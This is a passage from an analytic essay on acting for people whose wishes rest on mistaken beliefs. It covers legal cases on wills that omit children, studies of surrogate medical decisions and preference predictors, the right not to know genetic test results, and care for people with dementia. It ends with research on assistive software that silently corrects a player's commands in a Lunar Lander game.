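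McCoy's capacity came into question again after the Supreme Court's ruling. According to *McCoy v. Louisiana*, a wiki entry on the case, he left death row for a local prison to await a retrial, and prosecutors planned to charge him with first-degree murder again. His new lawyers told the judge that he didn't understand his situation and couldn't help them prepare his defence. In July 2024, the judge agreed with three doctors that he was unfit to proceed and sent him to a forensic hospital for treatment. That finding doesn't show that he was unfit at his original trial in 2011, when English took the decision away from him even though the commission's finding of competence still stood.

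## A will that left out a child thought dead

Abigail Irish of Rhode Island made her will on 4 December 1850 and died two days later, apparently believing that her only child, Robin Gifford, was dead. He was alive, but nobody could tell her so and ask whether she wanted to change anything. Robert McCoy, by contrast, could hear his lawyer's plan and object to it. A court had to either carry out the will Irish made or guess what she would have written if she had known her child was alive.

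Robin had left his family about ten years earlier, and nobody had heard from him since. The neighbours thought he was dead, and somebody had already administered his estate. Abigail left small sums to several people, including Robin's children. She left half of the rest to her brother-in-law John Dyer, whom she had been living with, and half to two nephews.

The man who wrote out her will testified that she had asked whether it mattered if she didn't mention her son Robin. He asked whether she thought Robin was living, and she said she supposed he had been dead for years. She offered to put his name in, because she expected someone to try to break the will. The witness also thought, though he wasn't certain, that she had said her gifts to the grandchildren were in place of what Robin would have had.

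### A written reason and a missing name

An English court had corrected a similar mistake in *Campbell v French* (1797). A man had left legacies in his will, then wrote in a codicil (a later addition to the will) that he was revoking them because the legatees were dead. The legatees proved they were alive, and the court held that he had not revoked their legacies.

In *Gifford v. Dyer* (1852), Chief Justice Greene of Rhode Island cited that decision but upheld Abigail's will. He thought it "very apparent" that she would have made the same will if she had known Robin was living. Greene said that even if she would have made a different one, he could correct the will only if its text showed both the mistake and what she would have done without it. Her will didn't mention Robin, so it showed neither.

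Greene's two reasons are hard to reconcile. The will didn't mention Robin, so Greene could have learned only from outside evidence that the testator meant to leave him nothing. He seems to have relied on the witness's account to support the will, while ruling that nobody could use such evidence to correct one. The account also isn't very clear. If the grandchildren's legacies were in place of Robin's share, she might have given him a share had she known he was alive.

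But Greene's requirement does reflect an important difference between the cases. The man in the English case had already written down how much the legatees should get, so his original gifts took effect once the court disregarded the revocation. Even if a court had corrected for Abigail's mistake about Robin, it would not have known whether to give him one dollar or the whole estate.

Lawyers came to explain cases like Campbell by treating the revocation as conditional. According to textbooks that the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania quoted in 1889, a revocation expressly based on a false assumption doesn't take effect, because the condition it depends on has failed. The man who wrote the codicil had probably never thought of such a condition. The courts imagined what he would have done if he had known that one fact, and read the result into his codicil.

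They did this cautiously, as the New York Surrogate's Court (1901) observed. The Supreme Court of Connecticut discussed a New Jersey case in which a testator revoked a legacy, giving as his reason that he had provided the legatee with a permanent home. He had not, but the court in that case let the revocation stand. One difference from Campbell is that a man can easily be misinformed about a death, but he ought to know whether he has given somebody a home. If he knew that his reason was false, it can't have been what persuaded him.

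But people do forget what they have done. In a North Carolina case from the 1860s, a testator added a codicil leaving his grandson a legacy, explaining that he had disinherited him. His will had in fact already given the grandson a large legacy. The court let the grandson keep the large legacy and cancelled the new one. Like Lady Hood, who forgot her elder daughter's first payment, the grandfather had tried to correct an inequality that didn't exist.

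Lady Hood was alive to ask for her money back. Palmer, in *Dependent Relative Revocation and Its Relation to Relief for Mistake*, explains that courts have given much less help with mistakes in wills than with mistakes in lifetime gifts. The giver would know best what they believed and what they would have done had they known the truth. When the giver is dead, courts worry that other people's testimony is untrustworthy, and the witnesses may well stand to inherit.

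### Rules that guess for everyone

A legislature can spare courts some of this guessing by deciding in advance what most parents would want. *Section 2-302. Omitted Children. Uniform Probate Code* (2015) reproduces one such rule, from an American model law, and its official commentary. If a parent leaves a living child out of a will solely because the parent believes the child is dead, the child inherits as if born after the parent made the will. Courts may use evidence from outside the will to decide whether that was the only reason. Utah has enacted the same rule.

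Suppose a mother leaves $10,000 to Ann and $5,000 to Ben, and leaves out Clara because she thinks Clara is dead. Under the code, Clara gets an equal third of the $15,000, or $5,000. This comes out of the other two gifts in proportion to their size, so Ann keeps $6,667 and Ben keeps $3,333. Clara now has more than Ben, although nothing shows that their mother would have preferred her to him. The rule's result is reasonable for families in general, but it may not be what this mother would have asked for.

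The result can be more drastic for an only child. The child takes what they would have received without a will, unless the will left almost everything to the child's other parent and that parent is alive and able to inherit. If Abigail had no surviving husband, Robin could have taken her whole estate, including the money she left to his own children. But he would have had to show that she left him out solely because she thought he was dead, and the witness's account would have made that difficult.

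The exception for the other parent is based on research, cited in the code's commentary, suggesting that people with children tend to leave everything to their surviving spouse, especially when the estate is small. The commentary infers that these parents are trusting the spouse to look after the children rather than disinheriting them.

Legislatures also have to decide whether ignorance counts as a mistake. In an English case from 1815, a man left land to his niece and died without knowing that his wife was pregnant. The court refused to treat the will as revoked, so his daughter didn't get the land. Lord Ellenborough worried that if a new moral duty to provide for a child could revoke a will, the birth of every later child would revoke it too. In California, by contrast, a child left out solely because the parent didn't know of the birth gets the same share as one whom the parent thought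 was dead, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*.

Rhode Island also has a statute protecting omitted children, but it gives a child nothing if the parent left them out intentionally and not by accident or mistake. *Jackson v. Blomstedt* confirms that evidence from outside the will can show this intention. The Supreme Court of Rhode Island (1944) applied the statute to a mother who had left everything to her son Herbert. It found that she believed her other son, William, was dead, meant to leave him nothing, and had not omitted him by mistake. The court treated a deliberate choice as if it couldn't also be mistaken. The mother did mean to leave William out, just as Mrs Philipp meant to send her money abroad, but either decision could rest on a false belief.

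### Correcting the words or correcting the reason

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed a more general remedy in section 12.1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Property*. It would let a court change even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence shows both that a mistake of fact or law affected specific terms and what the testator intended. The mistake can be in the wording or in the testator's reasons for choosing those terms. "Clear and convincing" is a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

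The Restatement therefore drops Greene's requirement that everything appear in the will but keeps his question about what the testator would have done. Under this rule, Robin could have called witnesses to show that his mother would have left him, say, a third of her estate. Without such evidence, he would still have lost.

English law is narrower. Under the Administration of Justice Act 1982, a court can rectify a will that fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or because the person preparing it misunderstood the instructions. In *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), a husband and wife had accidentally signed each other's wills. The UK Supreme Court treated this as a clerical error and corrected the husband's will. He had never wanted the words in the will he signed, and his intentions were clear from the one his wife had signed.

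This remedy wouldn't have helped Robin, because the man who wrote Abigail's will apparently understood her and wrote what she asked for. Rectifying a will, like fetching Donnellan's book from beside the table, gives people what they already wanted. Changing Abigail's will would have meant replacing her request with a different one. An English child left out of a parent's will can ask a court for reasonable financial provision from the estate, but the court then decides what is reasonable for the child, not just what the parent would have written.

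### Relatives who decide for patients

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient can no longer make decisions. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70 percent of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves.

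Under the standard ethical framework, a patient's written instructions come first. If there are none, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, uses *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If too little is known about the patient's preferences, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient. Like a court correcting a will, the surrogate must predict the decision of someone they can't ask, although the patient may not have made a mistaken request.

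Researchers can test how well people do this by studying patients who are still able to answer. The patient says whether they would want a particular treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation while in a lasting coma, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

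Agreement was similar in later work. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median agreement of 71 percent and a range of 33 to 100 percent.

These percentages can make surrogates look more perceptive than they are, because many choices are easy to predict without knowing the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. The table compares the surrogates' predictions with guessing the most common answer for every patient, a result that can be calculated from the study's figures.

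| Choice | Surrogates' predictions correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three cases, the surrogates would have done slightly better by ignoring what they knew about their relative, provided they knew what most patients wanted. Only five patients would have refused the clot-dissolving drug, and the surrogates identified one of them.

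The study also reports *kappa*, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance. It is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the actual rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance. In the first choice, 97.5 percent of patients and 97.5 percent of surrogates said yes to the drug, so they would have agreed about 95.1 percent of the time even if paired at random. Kappa is therefore only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. For another choice, about joining a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

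The evidence is mixed on whether families' discussions of treatment preferences help surrogates predict what a patient would want. The 2006 review found that these discussions didn't make surrogates more accurate. The dementia review includes a small study from 1994 in which surrogates who had discussed preferences were considerably more accurate, and another from 1997 in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that discussions may only make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. That would be harmful if surrogates became more confident without becoming more accurate.

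Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. A daughter asked what her father would choose may answer based on her own wish that he live. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found relatives made better predictions when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

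### Predicting a patient from other patients

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether a simple rule based on public opinion could do as well as a relative. In one national survey, 75 percent of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1 percent chance of an acceptable life.

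The resulting rule predicts that a patient wants treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts that they don't. When the researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies, it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for the surrogates. The surrogates scored higher than their usual 68 percent, probably because the rule could be tested only on easier scenarios. Many scenarios also gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to classify descriptions such as "unlikely" as good or bad news.

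The rule uses only the patient's medical prospects. A more detailed *preference predictor* could also use age, religion and other characteristics that turn out to matter. In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed going further by training a language model on a patient's own writing and past decisions, to predict what that patient would choose rather than what similar people choose.

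Such a model might pick up things that a relative has forgotten, but it could also draw the wrong conclusion from what a man wrote. If he complained about hospitals in emails to his brother, he may have meant the parking rather than the medical care. His writing may also be twenty years old or leave out his deepest convictions. A useful test would compare the model with both his relatives and a simple rule, such as always guessing the most common answer. If 80 percent of people give the same answer to a question, a model that is right 80 percent of the time may have learned nothing about him.

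*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, who raised concerns besides accuracy. Twenty-one supported the idea of preference predictors, and the other five wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should control how the decision is made, and some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

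The worry about expensive care is a good reason not to let a hospital's predictor make the final decision, but not a reason to keep the prediction from a daughter who is struggling to decide. She may know that her father is in the minority who would want treatment. If she doesn't, the prediction could ease some of the burden. Shalowitz and colleagues also suggested letting people choose in advance between a relative and a predictor. This seems fairest, because some patients care most about getting the treatment they would have wanted, while others want their family to decide even if the family guesses wrong.

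### When a guess is likely to be right

All these studies compare predictions with what healthy or at least competent people say about imagined illnesses. Nobody can check whether those people would answer the same way in a coma. The patient's earlier answer is also a guess about an unfamiliar situation, although the patient is more entitled than anyone else to make it.

A taxi driver has a better than 68 percent chance of knowing which station his passenger would want, because she has told him which train she is catching and he needs to correct only her belief about how to reach it. A daughter deciding about a ventilator has to know how much disability her father would accept for a chance to live, and he may never have decided that himself. The man who wrote the codicil in Campbell is more like the passenger, since he had already said whom he wanted to benefit and by how much, but Abigail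 had never said what she would give a living son.

The rough calculation about Fred's boxes implies that a helper who is only 68 percent sure what someone would request if informed should go to nearly three times as much trouble to ask as one who is 95 percent sure. So if a decision can be delayed, doctors who expect the patient to wake up tomorrow have a strong reason to wait.

A person can also say in advance what they would want if they turned out to be mistaken. The man writing Abigail's will asked whether she thought her son was living, but he could also have asked what she wanted to happen if Robin came home. One sentence in the will would have been enough to record her answer. Under the Uniform Probate Code, even a simple statement that she intended to leave nothing to any child, living or yet to be born, would have prevented a court from giving him a share.

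## False beliefs a person prefers to keep

Abigail Irish would presumably have been glad to hear that the son she left out of her will was alive. Other people would rather not hear what a helper could tell them, and some say so in advance.

*The relative importance of undesirable truths* (Bortolotti, 2012) describes a father and son, Francis and George, who may both carry the gene for Huntington's disease. The disease damages the brain, causing involuntary movements and eventually dementia. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and there is no cure, although researchers have begun to find promising therapies. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the disease, and a genetic test can show whether they have. George wants to take the test, but Francis would rather live without knowing.

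Suppose Francis is 45 and has no symptoms. He wants to work until he is 67, then buy a boat and sail round the world, and he asks Nora, a financial planner, for help. His plan assumes he will stay healthy, and he tells her he doesn't want to hear anything about his genes.

### Planning without the answer

Francis knows that he may have the gene and has decided to plan as if he doesn't have it, so his request doesn't yet rest on a false belief.

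His risk is also lower than it was at birth. If half of all carriers had symptoms by 45, then out of 100 people with an affected parent, 25 carriers and 50 non-carriers would still be free of symptoms at his age. His chance of carrying the gene would be 25 in 75, or one in three, so it isn't a mistake for him to plan for not having it.

Nora can therefore make the plan Francis wants. She can also ask what should happen to his savings if he had to stop work at 55, which he can answer without taking a test. She should ask all her clients this, since people fall ill for many reasons.

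Nora's position changes if George tests positive and tells her. The disease runs in Francis's family, so George must have inherited the gene from him. Nora now knows something that would probably change Francis's plans and might lead him to buy the boat this year. If he were merely asking for the wrong station, she should tell him, but in this case he has asked her not to.

### How common it is to decline

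Francis's choice is the usual one. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn*, only about 10 to 15 percent of people who know they are at risk have taken the test since it became available, and that share has hardly changed. HealthDay (2019) reports a survey of 733 people who took part in a long-running study of Huntington's but chose not to learn their own results. The two most common reasons, each given by 66 percent, were that there is no effective treatment and that they couldn't undo the knowledge.

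The second reason is a good one, because someone can decline the test now and take it next year, but they can't unlearn the result. By waiting, though, they give up any planning they could have done in the meantime.

People who do take the test may cope better than they feared. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026) describes a synthesis of eight studies in which participants felt fear and anticipatory grief before testing, but many later found a renewed sense of agency. But these people had gone through testing, so their experience is a poor guide to how Francis would feel if Nora told him against his wishes.

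Reluctance to know extends well beyond genes. In 2017, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra’s Regret*, reported on interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. They were studying *deliberate ignorance*, which means choosing not to know the answer to a question that matters to you, even when the answer is free. The German results were:

| Question | Would not want to know |
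|---|---|
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| How a football match you have recorded ended | 76.9% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
| Whether a sapphire you bought is genuine | 48.6% |
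| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall. Only 1.1 percent of the Germans and 0.6 percent of the Spaniards wanted to know everything.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these answers by anticipated regret, proposing that people avoid whichever choice could lead to the greatest regret. A 50-year-old might expect her satisfaction with life to fall by 50 points if she learned she would die early, and to rise by 20 if she learned she would live long. The possible loss is larger, so she declines to know, however unlikely an early death may be. This rule would give Francis the same answer whether his risk was one in three or one in a hundred, which seems too simple. The evidence is also modest. The theory predicts that people who avoid risk with money will choose ignorance more often, and they did, but only by about 3 or 4 percentage points on average.

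Nobody could have told the participants when they would die, so their answers had no consequences for them. The sapphire question is more realistic, and it comes closest to measuring whether people would protect a belief that might be false. But the test in that question cost €50 and the buyer could not return the stone, so some of those who refused the test may just have wanted to save the money.

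The survey also suggests that a helper can't easily generalise from one refusal to another. A man who hates hearing football scores early, for example, may still want his test result. People who didn't want to know about one death usually didn't want to know about the other, but their answers about pleasant surprises did little to predict their answers about bad news.

### The right not to know in law

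The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), a treaty often called the Oviedo Convention, entitles people to know any information collected about their health. Article 10(2) adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), a moral commitment by governments rather than a treaty, similarly calls in Article 5(c) for respect for each person's right to decide whether to be told their genetic results.

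A patient who uses this right can still give valid consent. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention gives the example of someone who agrees to the removal of a cyst but doesn't want to know what it is. By the same reasoning, Francis's instructions to Nora are still his own, even though he chose to give them without knowing his result.

Some countries have written the right not to know into their own laws. Under Germany's *Human Genetic Examination Act* (2009), a patient who consents to a genetic test also decides whether the doctor will disclose the result or destroy it. The German Huntington's association (DHH) quotes the act in its *Infoblatt Genetische Untersuchung* to show families that doctors must explain this right before a test. French law has protected a patient's wish not to know since 2002, except when other people are at risk of transmission.

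The convention allows exceptions too. The Council of Europe's report says that a patient may need to know about a predisposition if knowing is the only way to take preventive measures, and that another person's interest in avoiding a disease may outweigh the patient's wish not to know. It leaves the balance between these interests to national law. Neither exception clearly applies to Francis. He can't prevent Huntington's, and his relatives already know it runs in the family.

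The bioethicist Roberto Andorno would allow a doctor to tell relatives only if this is necessary to avoid serious harm to them and some treatment or prevention is available. Requiring a treatment seems too strict. If Francis had a daughter who was planning a pregnancy, she could use the information even though the disease has no cure. But she could also take the test herself, so nobody would need to tell Francis anything. The harder problem is that George would struggle to keep his result from his father at home, as Bortolotti notes.

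A German court has limited who in a family can claim the right not to know. Thissen reports in *Arzt haftet nicht für psychische Folgen der Diagnosemitteilung* that a doctor diagnosed a man with Huntington's in 2011 and, with his permission, told his ex-wife, the mother of his children. She became depressed and sued. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice held that the doctor wasn't liable. The right not to know belonged to the children, and their mother, who had no genetic risk herself, couldn't claim it in her own name.

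*Haftung des Arztes für Depressionen der Mutter* (Hebecker and Lutzi, 2015) explains that the court treated learning about a child's possible illness as a risk that all parents run. Hebecker and Lutzi agree with the result but would have looked more closely at how the doctor broke the news, since he may have had a duty to do so gently. They also think the case could have gone differently if he had forced the information on the children. If Nora told Francis, she would be forcing such information on the person whose genes it concerns.

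### Can someone choose ignorance autonomously?

Andorno bases the right not to know on autonomy. He thinks patients should choose what information they receive, just as they choose their treatment. As *The Right to Know* summarises his argument, disclosing unwanted information takes that choice away from the patient.

Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy*, reply by distinguishing autonomy from liberty. If Nora tells Francis his result against his will, she may interfere with his liberty, but on their view she doesn't violate his autonomy, because he needs the information to make autonomous decisions. A man who doesn't know that he has five years left rather than twenty-five will get many of his priorities wrong. Rhodes, whom Bortolotti quotes, argues more sharply that if autonomy gives me a right to determine my own course, it "cannot also be the ground for not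 ..."

The example of the man with five years left fits Francis, who may postpone his voyage until he is too ill to sail. But the same reasoning would apply to almost everyone, since hardly anyone knows how long they will live, and we don't usually conclude that they can't govern their own lives. Harris and Keywood could answer that Francis can find out and most people can't. That makes him more responsible for his ignorance, but it doesn't explain why his decisions would be less his own.

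Bortolotti gives a better account of which kinds of ignorance threaten autonomy. She imagines Gina, who plans to have children without knowing that she is infertile. Gina's plan may fail, but it is still hers. In another version, Gina plans to have children because everyone around her expects it, and she hasn't noticed that she doesn't much want them. This ignorance is more serious, because her plan doesn't reflect what she cares about. Francis is like the infertile Gina. He knows he loves sailing and dreads living in fear of the disease, and the missing fact affects only how well his plan will work.

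Rhodes also assumes that Francis has stopped determining his course. But he has chosen to leave one fact out of his decisions, for a reason he can explain. Learning his result wouldn't let him avoid having the gene, whereas Mill's buyer of poison can read the label and decide not to drink.

Andorno's position also has limits. If a patient demands a drug but refuses the genetic test that would show whether it will harm her, Andorno thinks the doctor should probably not prescribe it, because the test is part of treating her properly. So a person's right not to hear something doesn't include a right to whatever help they want without hearing it. Nora may decline to draw up a plan she expects to fail, although if she refuses just after seeing George, Francis may guess why.

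Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, argue that the two camps disagree less than they appear to. Autonomy can't support an unlimited right even if it means doing what one wants, and it can't rule the right out completely even if it means a duty to govern oneself. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, would drop the word "right" and treat the wish not to know as one consideration among several. Even Harris and Keywood deny only a right that overrides competing claims, and they accept that there isn't always a duty to force information on unwilling people. All of them could agree that Nora should keep quiet if nobody else needs the information and Francis would gain little from it, but they may disagree when he stands to lose his last good years by not knowing.

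### A question that gives away the answer

Nora could ask Francis, "Would you want to know if I had learned something about your health?", but he would immediately wonder what she had learned.

How much a doctor reveals by asking patients whether they want to know a result depends on whom else she asks. Suppose 10 out of 100 patients have a serious genetic finding, and the doctor asks all 10 of them and 18 of the other 90. A patient who is asked can work out that the chance of having a serious finding has risen from 10 percent to 10 in 28, or about 36 percent. That chance would be 100 percent if the doctor asked only the 10 with the finding, and would stay at 10 percent if she asked all 100 patients.

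The remedy is to ask everyone, before the results are in, whether they want to know them. German law does this by making the choice part of the consent to a test. The doctor must then respect that choice even when the news is good, because if a clinic phoned people with good results who had asked not to know, those who got no call would learn that their results were bad.

Many people have genetic risks that no doctor has asked them about. Andorno suggests a public register, like those for organ donors, where people could record in advance whether they want to know. He thinks the right not to know applies only when someone has explicitly expressed that wish, because doctors normally have a duty to inform. Graeme Laurie, who bases the right on privacy rather than autonomy, would require anyone planning an unrequested disclosure to justify it first. Laurie's rule is safer when nothing can be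 done about a disease, but Andorno's is safer when a patient could still prevent it.

The advance question also needs to be specific. A stretch of repeated DNA causes Huntington's disease, and the length of the repeat is the main influence on when symptoms begin (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025, *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*). Someone might want to know whether they will become ill but not roughly when.

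A refusal can rest on a mistaken premise. Suppose Francis declines the test because nothing can be done, and then a treatment appears that works only before symptoms start. Nora can tell him about the treatment without mentioning his gene, and he can decide again whether he wants his result. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* discusses the argument that the right not to know made sense for Huntington's but no longer does now that genetic tests offer great benefits. It replies that this assumes something can be done, which isn't true of every finding. Keeping people up to date about treatments avoids having to decide for all of them at once whether the right still makes sense.

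Nora has no new treatment to mention. If she suddenly urges Francis to insure himself against illness, he may guess what George told her. If she rearranges his savings so that he can retire at 55, she is making a silent substitution, and he may discover it when he can't afford the boat. The best she can do is rely on the precautions they discussed before George's test, or pass the work to a colleague who doesn't know the result and can advise Francis honestly. He may lose years of sailing as a result, but he knew that when he asked not to be told.

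### Asking for reassurance

So far Francis has wanted not to know, which is different from wanting to believe something false. He can say "I may have it, but don't tell me" without being wrong about anything. Suppose he says instead, "Tell me I haven't got it." Nora's silence would no longer satisfy him, and she would have to lie to do as he asks.

When Francis only wants not to know, Nora can honestly carry out his request as made, and his wish rules out telling him. His informed request is hard to use as a guide. If he knew, he might want to set sail at once. But Railton's question is what an informed Francis would want for the Francis who doesn't know, and he might well want Nora to go on saying nothing.

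If Francis is ill but wants to believe that he is healthy, telling him the truth destroys the belief he wants to keep, and obeying him means deceiving him. He can't really arrange the deception in advance, either, because if he instructs a doctor to say "you're clear" whatever the result, hearing it will leave him as uncertain as before unless he has forgotten the instruction.

Other people have a false belief without having chosen to keep it. *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record*, a 2025 paper, considers teenagers whose medical records could reveal that a parent isn't their genetic parent. A boy who has never doubted who his father is hasn't declined to find out, because he doesn't know there is a question. An adult may suspect that the boy would rather not know, but that guess is much weaker evidence of what he wants than Francis's instruction. The paper adds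 that the harms of knowing and of not knowing are harder to weigh for family history than for medical information.

### Asking to go home to a mother who has died

Edith is 86, has dementia, and lives in a care home. Her mother died forty years ago, but most afternoons Edith puts on her coat and asks Sam, a care worker, to take her home, saying her mother will be worried.

Like the boy with the medical record, Edith has not decided to remain ignorant. Nobody can do what she asks, and it is unclear what she would ask for if she knew that her mother was dead. She would presumably stop asking to go to her, but she might then want her daughter, or a cup of tea, or to be left alone.

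Sam could correct Edith, which would treat her as an adult who can hear the truth. This may be right for someone in the early stages of dementia who asks directly and can remember the answer. But Edith may grieve as if her mother had just died, forget by supper, and ask again the next day. She could end up hearing of the death every day. Unlike Robert McCoy, who heard his lawyer and didn't believe him, Edith may believe Sam and then forget. If she can't remember what she was told, a decision she makes after hearing it is worth little.

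Sam may calm Edith faster by going along with her and saying that her mother has phoned and will come later. But Edith may then wait at the door all evening, and another care worker may tell her something different. Sam may also start lying to save time rather than to ease Edith's distress. When the psychologist Ian James and colleagues surveyed British care staff in 2006, nearly all of them said that they lied to residents. In interviews that Day and colleagues published in 2011, people with dementia generally accepted lies told in the person's own interest, but their view depended partly on whether the person would realise they were being lied to.

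Sam can also answer the feeling behind the request. He might say, "You're missing her. What was she like?" and walk with Edith while she talks, without confirming or denying that her mother is alive. He should also check for an ordinary cause, such as pain, needing the toilet, or noise when the shifts change. This approach draws on *validation therapy*, which the social worker Naomi Feil developed as an alternative to continually correcting people. There is little evidence that it works. In a 2003 Cochrane review, Neal and Barton Wright found only three trials, with 116 participants in all, and couldn't draw a conclusion from them.

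Professional guidance therefore rests more on ethics and experience than on trials. The Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, held an inquiry into the question and recommended in 2016 that carers start as close to the truth as they can, and that they look for another meaning in what the person says or try a distraction before they consider a lie. This seems sensible for Edith's usual request. But if she asks Sam directly, "Is my mother dead?", responding by asking what her mother was like would be an evasion. She may already half know, and he should probably tell her gently and stay with her.

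Edith could have given an instruction while she was still well, such as "If I ever ask for Mum, say she's at work". This can succeed where Francis's instruction couldn't, because Edith will have forgotten it. The Oviedo Convention requires doctors to take account of a patient's earlier wishes about medical treatment, and the Council of Europe's report mentions dementia as a reason for recording them. It adds that doctors needn't always follow these wishes, for instance if a long time has passed and medicine has advanced. Similar reasoning applies to a conversation about Edith's mother, though it isn't medical treatment. If Edith had said "never lie to me", Sam should try hard to comfort her without lying, though he needn't tell her every afternoon that her mother is dead.

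If Edith left no instructions, her daughter can suggest what Edith would have wanted, although relatives are often wrong about this. Sam can also learn from how Edith reacts: if she takes off her coat whenever her daughter phones, he can honestly offer her a call with her daughter the next time she asks to go home.

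## Machines that correct a user's mistake without saying so

Sam has to work out what Edith wants partly from how she behaves, because she forgets what he tells her. Engineers have built machines that also rely on their users' behaviour, because the users are steering something and there is no time to discuss each command.

An early related program, the "Do What I Mean" software of 1970, guessed what a programmer had intended and corrected errors automatically. Software that only fixes a misspelled command is still obeying the programmer. Correcting what a person believes about the world is a bigger step, which researchers tried in a 2018 experiment with a video game.

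### A lander that behaves as the pilot expects

In Lunar Lander, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observed that players crashed often and seemed to give commands suited to weaker gravity. The researchers therefore built a system that estimates which physics a player has in mind and then produces the result the player expected.

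The program first needs records of people trying to land at nine known sites. The researchers know what these players want, so they can treat bad commands as evidence of false beliefs. They assume that the probability of a command *a* in situation *s* is proportional to e^*Q*(*s*, *a*), where *Q* is how well the command would turn out under the physics the player believes in. The program tries many settings of the game's physics and favours those that make the recorded commands most probable. With only one landing site, it could settle on a useless answer, for example that the player believes every command leads straight to the site.

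Once it has this estimate, the system no longer requires information about where the player wants to land. For each command, it calculates where the lander would be a moment later if the player were right about the physics, then picks the command that will bring the lander closest to that point under the real physics. Suppose a player leaves the engines off, expecting to sink one metre. The lander would actually sink three metres with the engines off but only one with the main engine firing, so the system fires the main engine.

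This is silent substitution. The player asked to leave the engines off because she mistakenly believed gravity was weak. The system corrects for that mistake but still lets her choose where to go.

Twelve people played 45 rounds with the assistance and 45 without it, in varying order so that practice wouldn't favour either. They landed successfully far more often with assistance and crashed far less. The F statistics were 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, where a value near 1 would suggest no effect. The physics that best explained the players' commands ran more slowly than the real game, which fits the idea that they expected weaker forces. Players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

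| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

The first row suggests that players felt the system obeyed them better when it replaced their commands. The difference in the second row could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that they felt overridden.

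The third row is less reassuring, because players thought they understood the physics better when the system was hiding their mistake. Much like moving Fred's diamond into the box he asked for, the system made a false belief true for as long as it helped. Someone who learned to fly this way could be in trouble if the assistance failed.

False beliefs may not fully explain the crashes, either. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics but fall back on a simpler picture because they can't plan with the real one quickly enough. A preference for a slower game is consistent with slow reactions as well as with a mistake about gravity. The assistance could help in both cases, but it would be correcting a mistaken premise only if the user was wrong about gravity.

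### Explaining an action by wants and beliefs together

The lander system could estimate players' beliefs because the researchers already knew what the players wanted. Usually a helper knows neither a person's beliefs nor their goals for certain. The standard technique for inferring goals from actions, *inverse reinforcement learning*, normally assumes that people pursue their goals well apart from random errors. A person with a lasting false belief violates this assumption because the errors it causes are not random.

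Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, estimated wants and beliefs together. The core of their method is Bayes' rule:

P(want, belief | act) ∝ P(act | want, belief) × P(want, belief)

A combination of want and belief explains an act well if it would make the act likely and was plausible to begin with. The full version also allows for random error and giving in to temptation.

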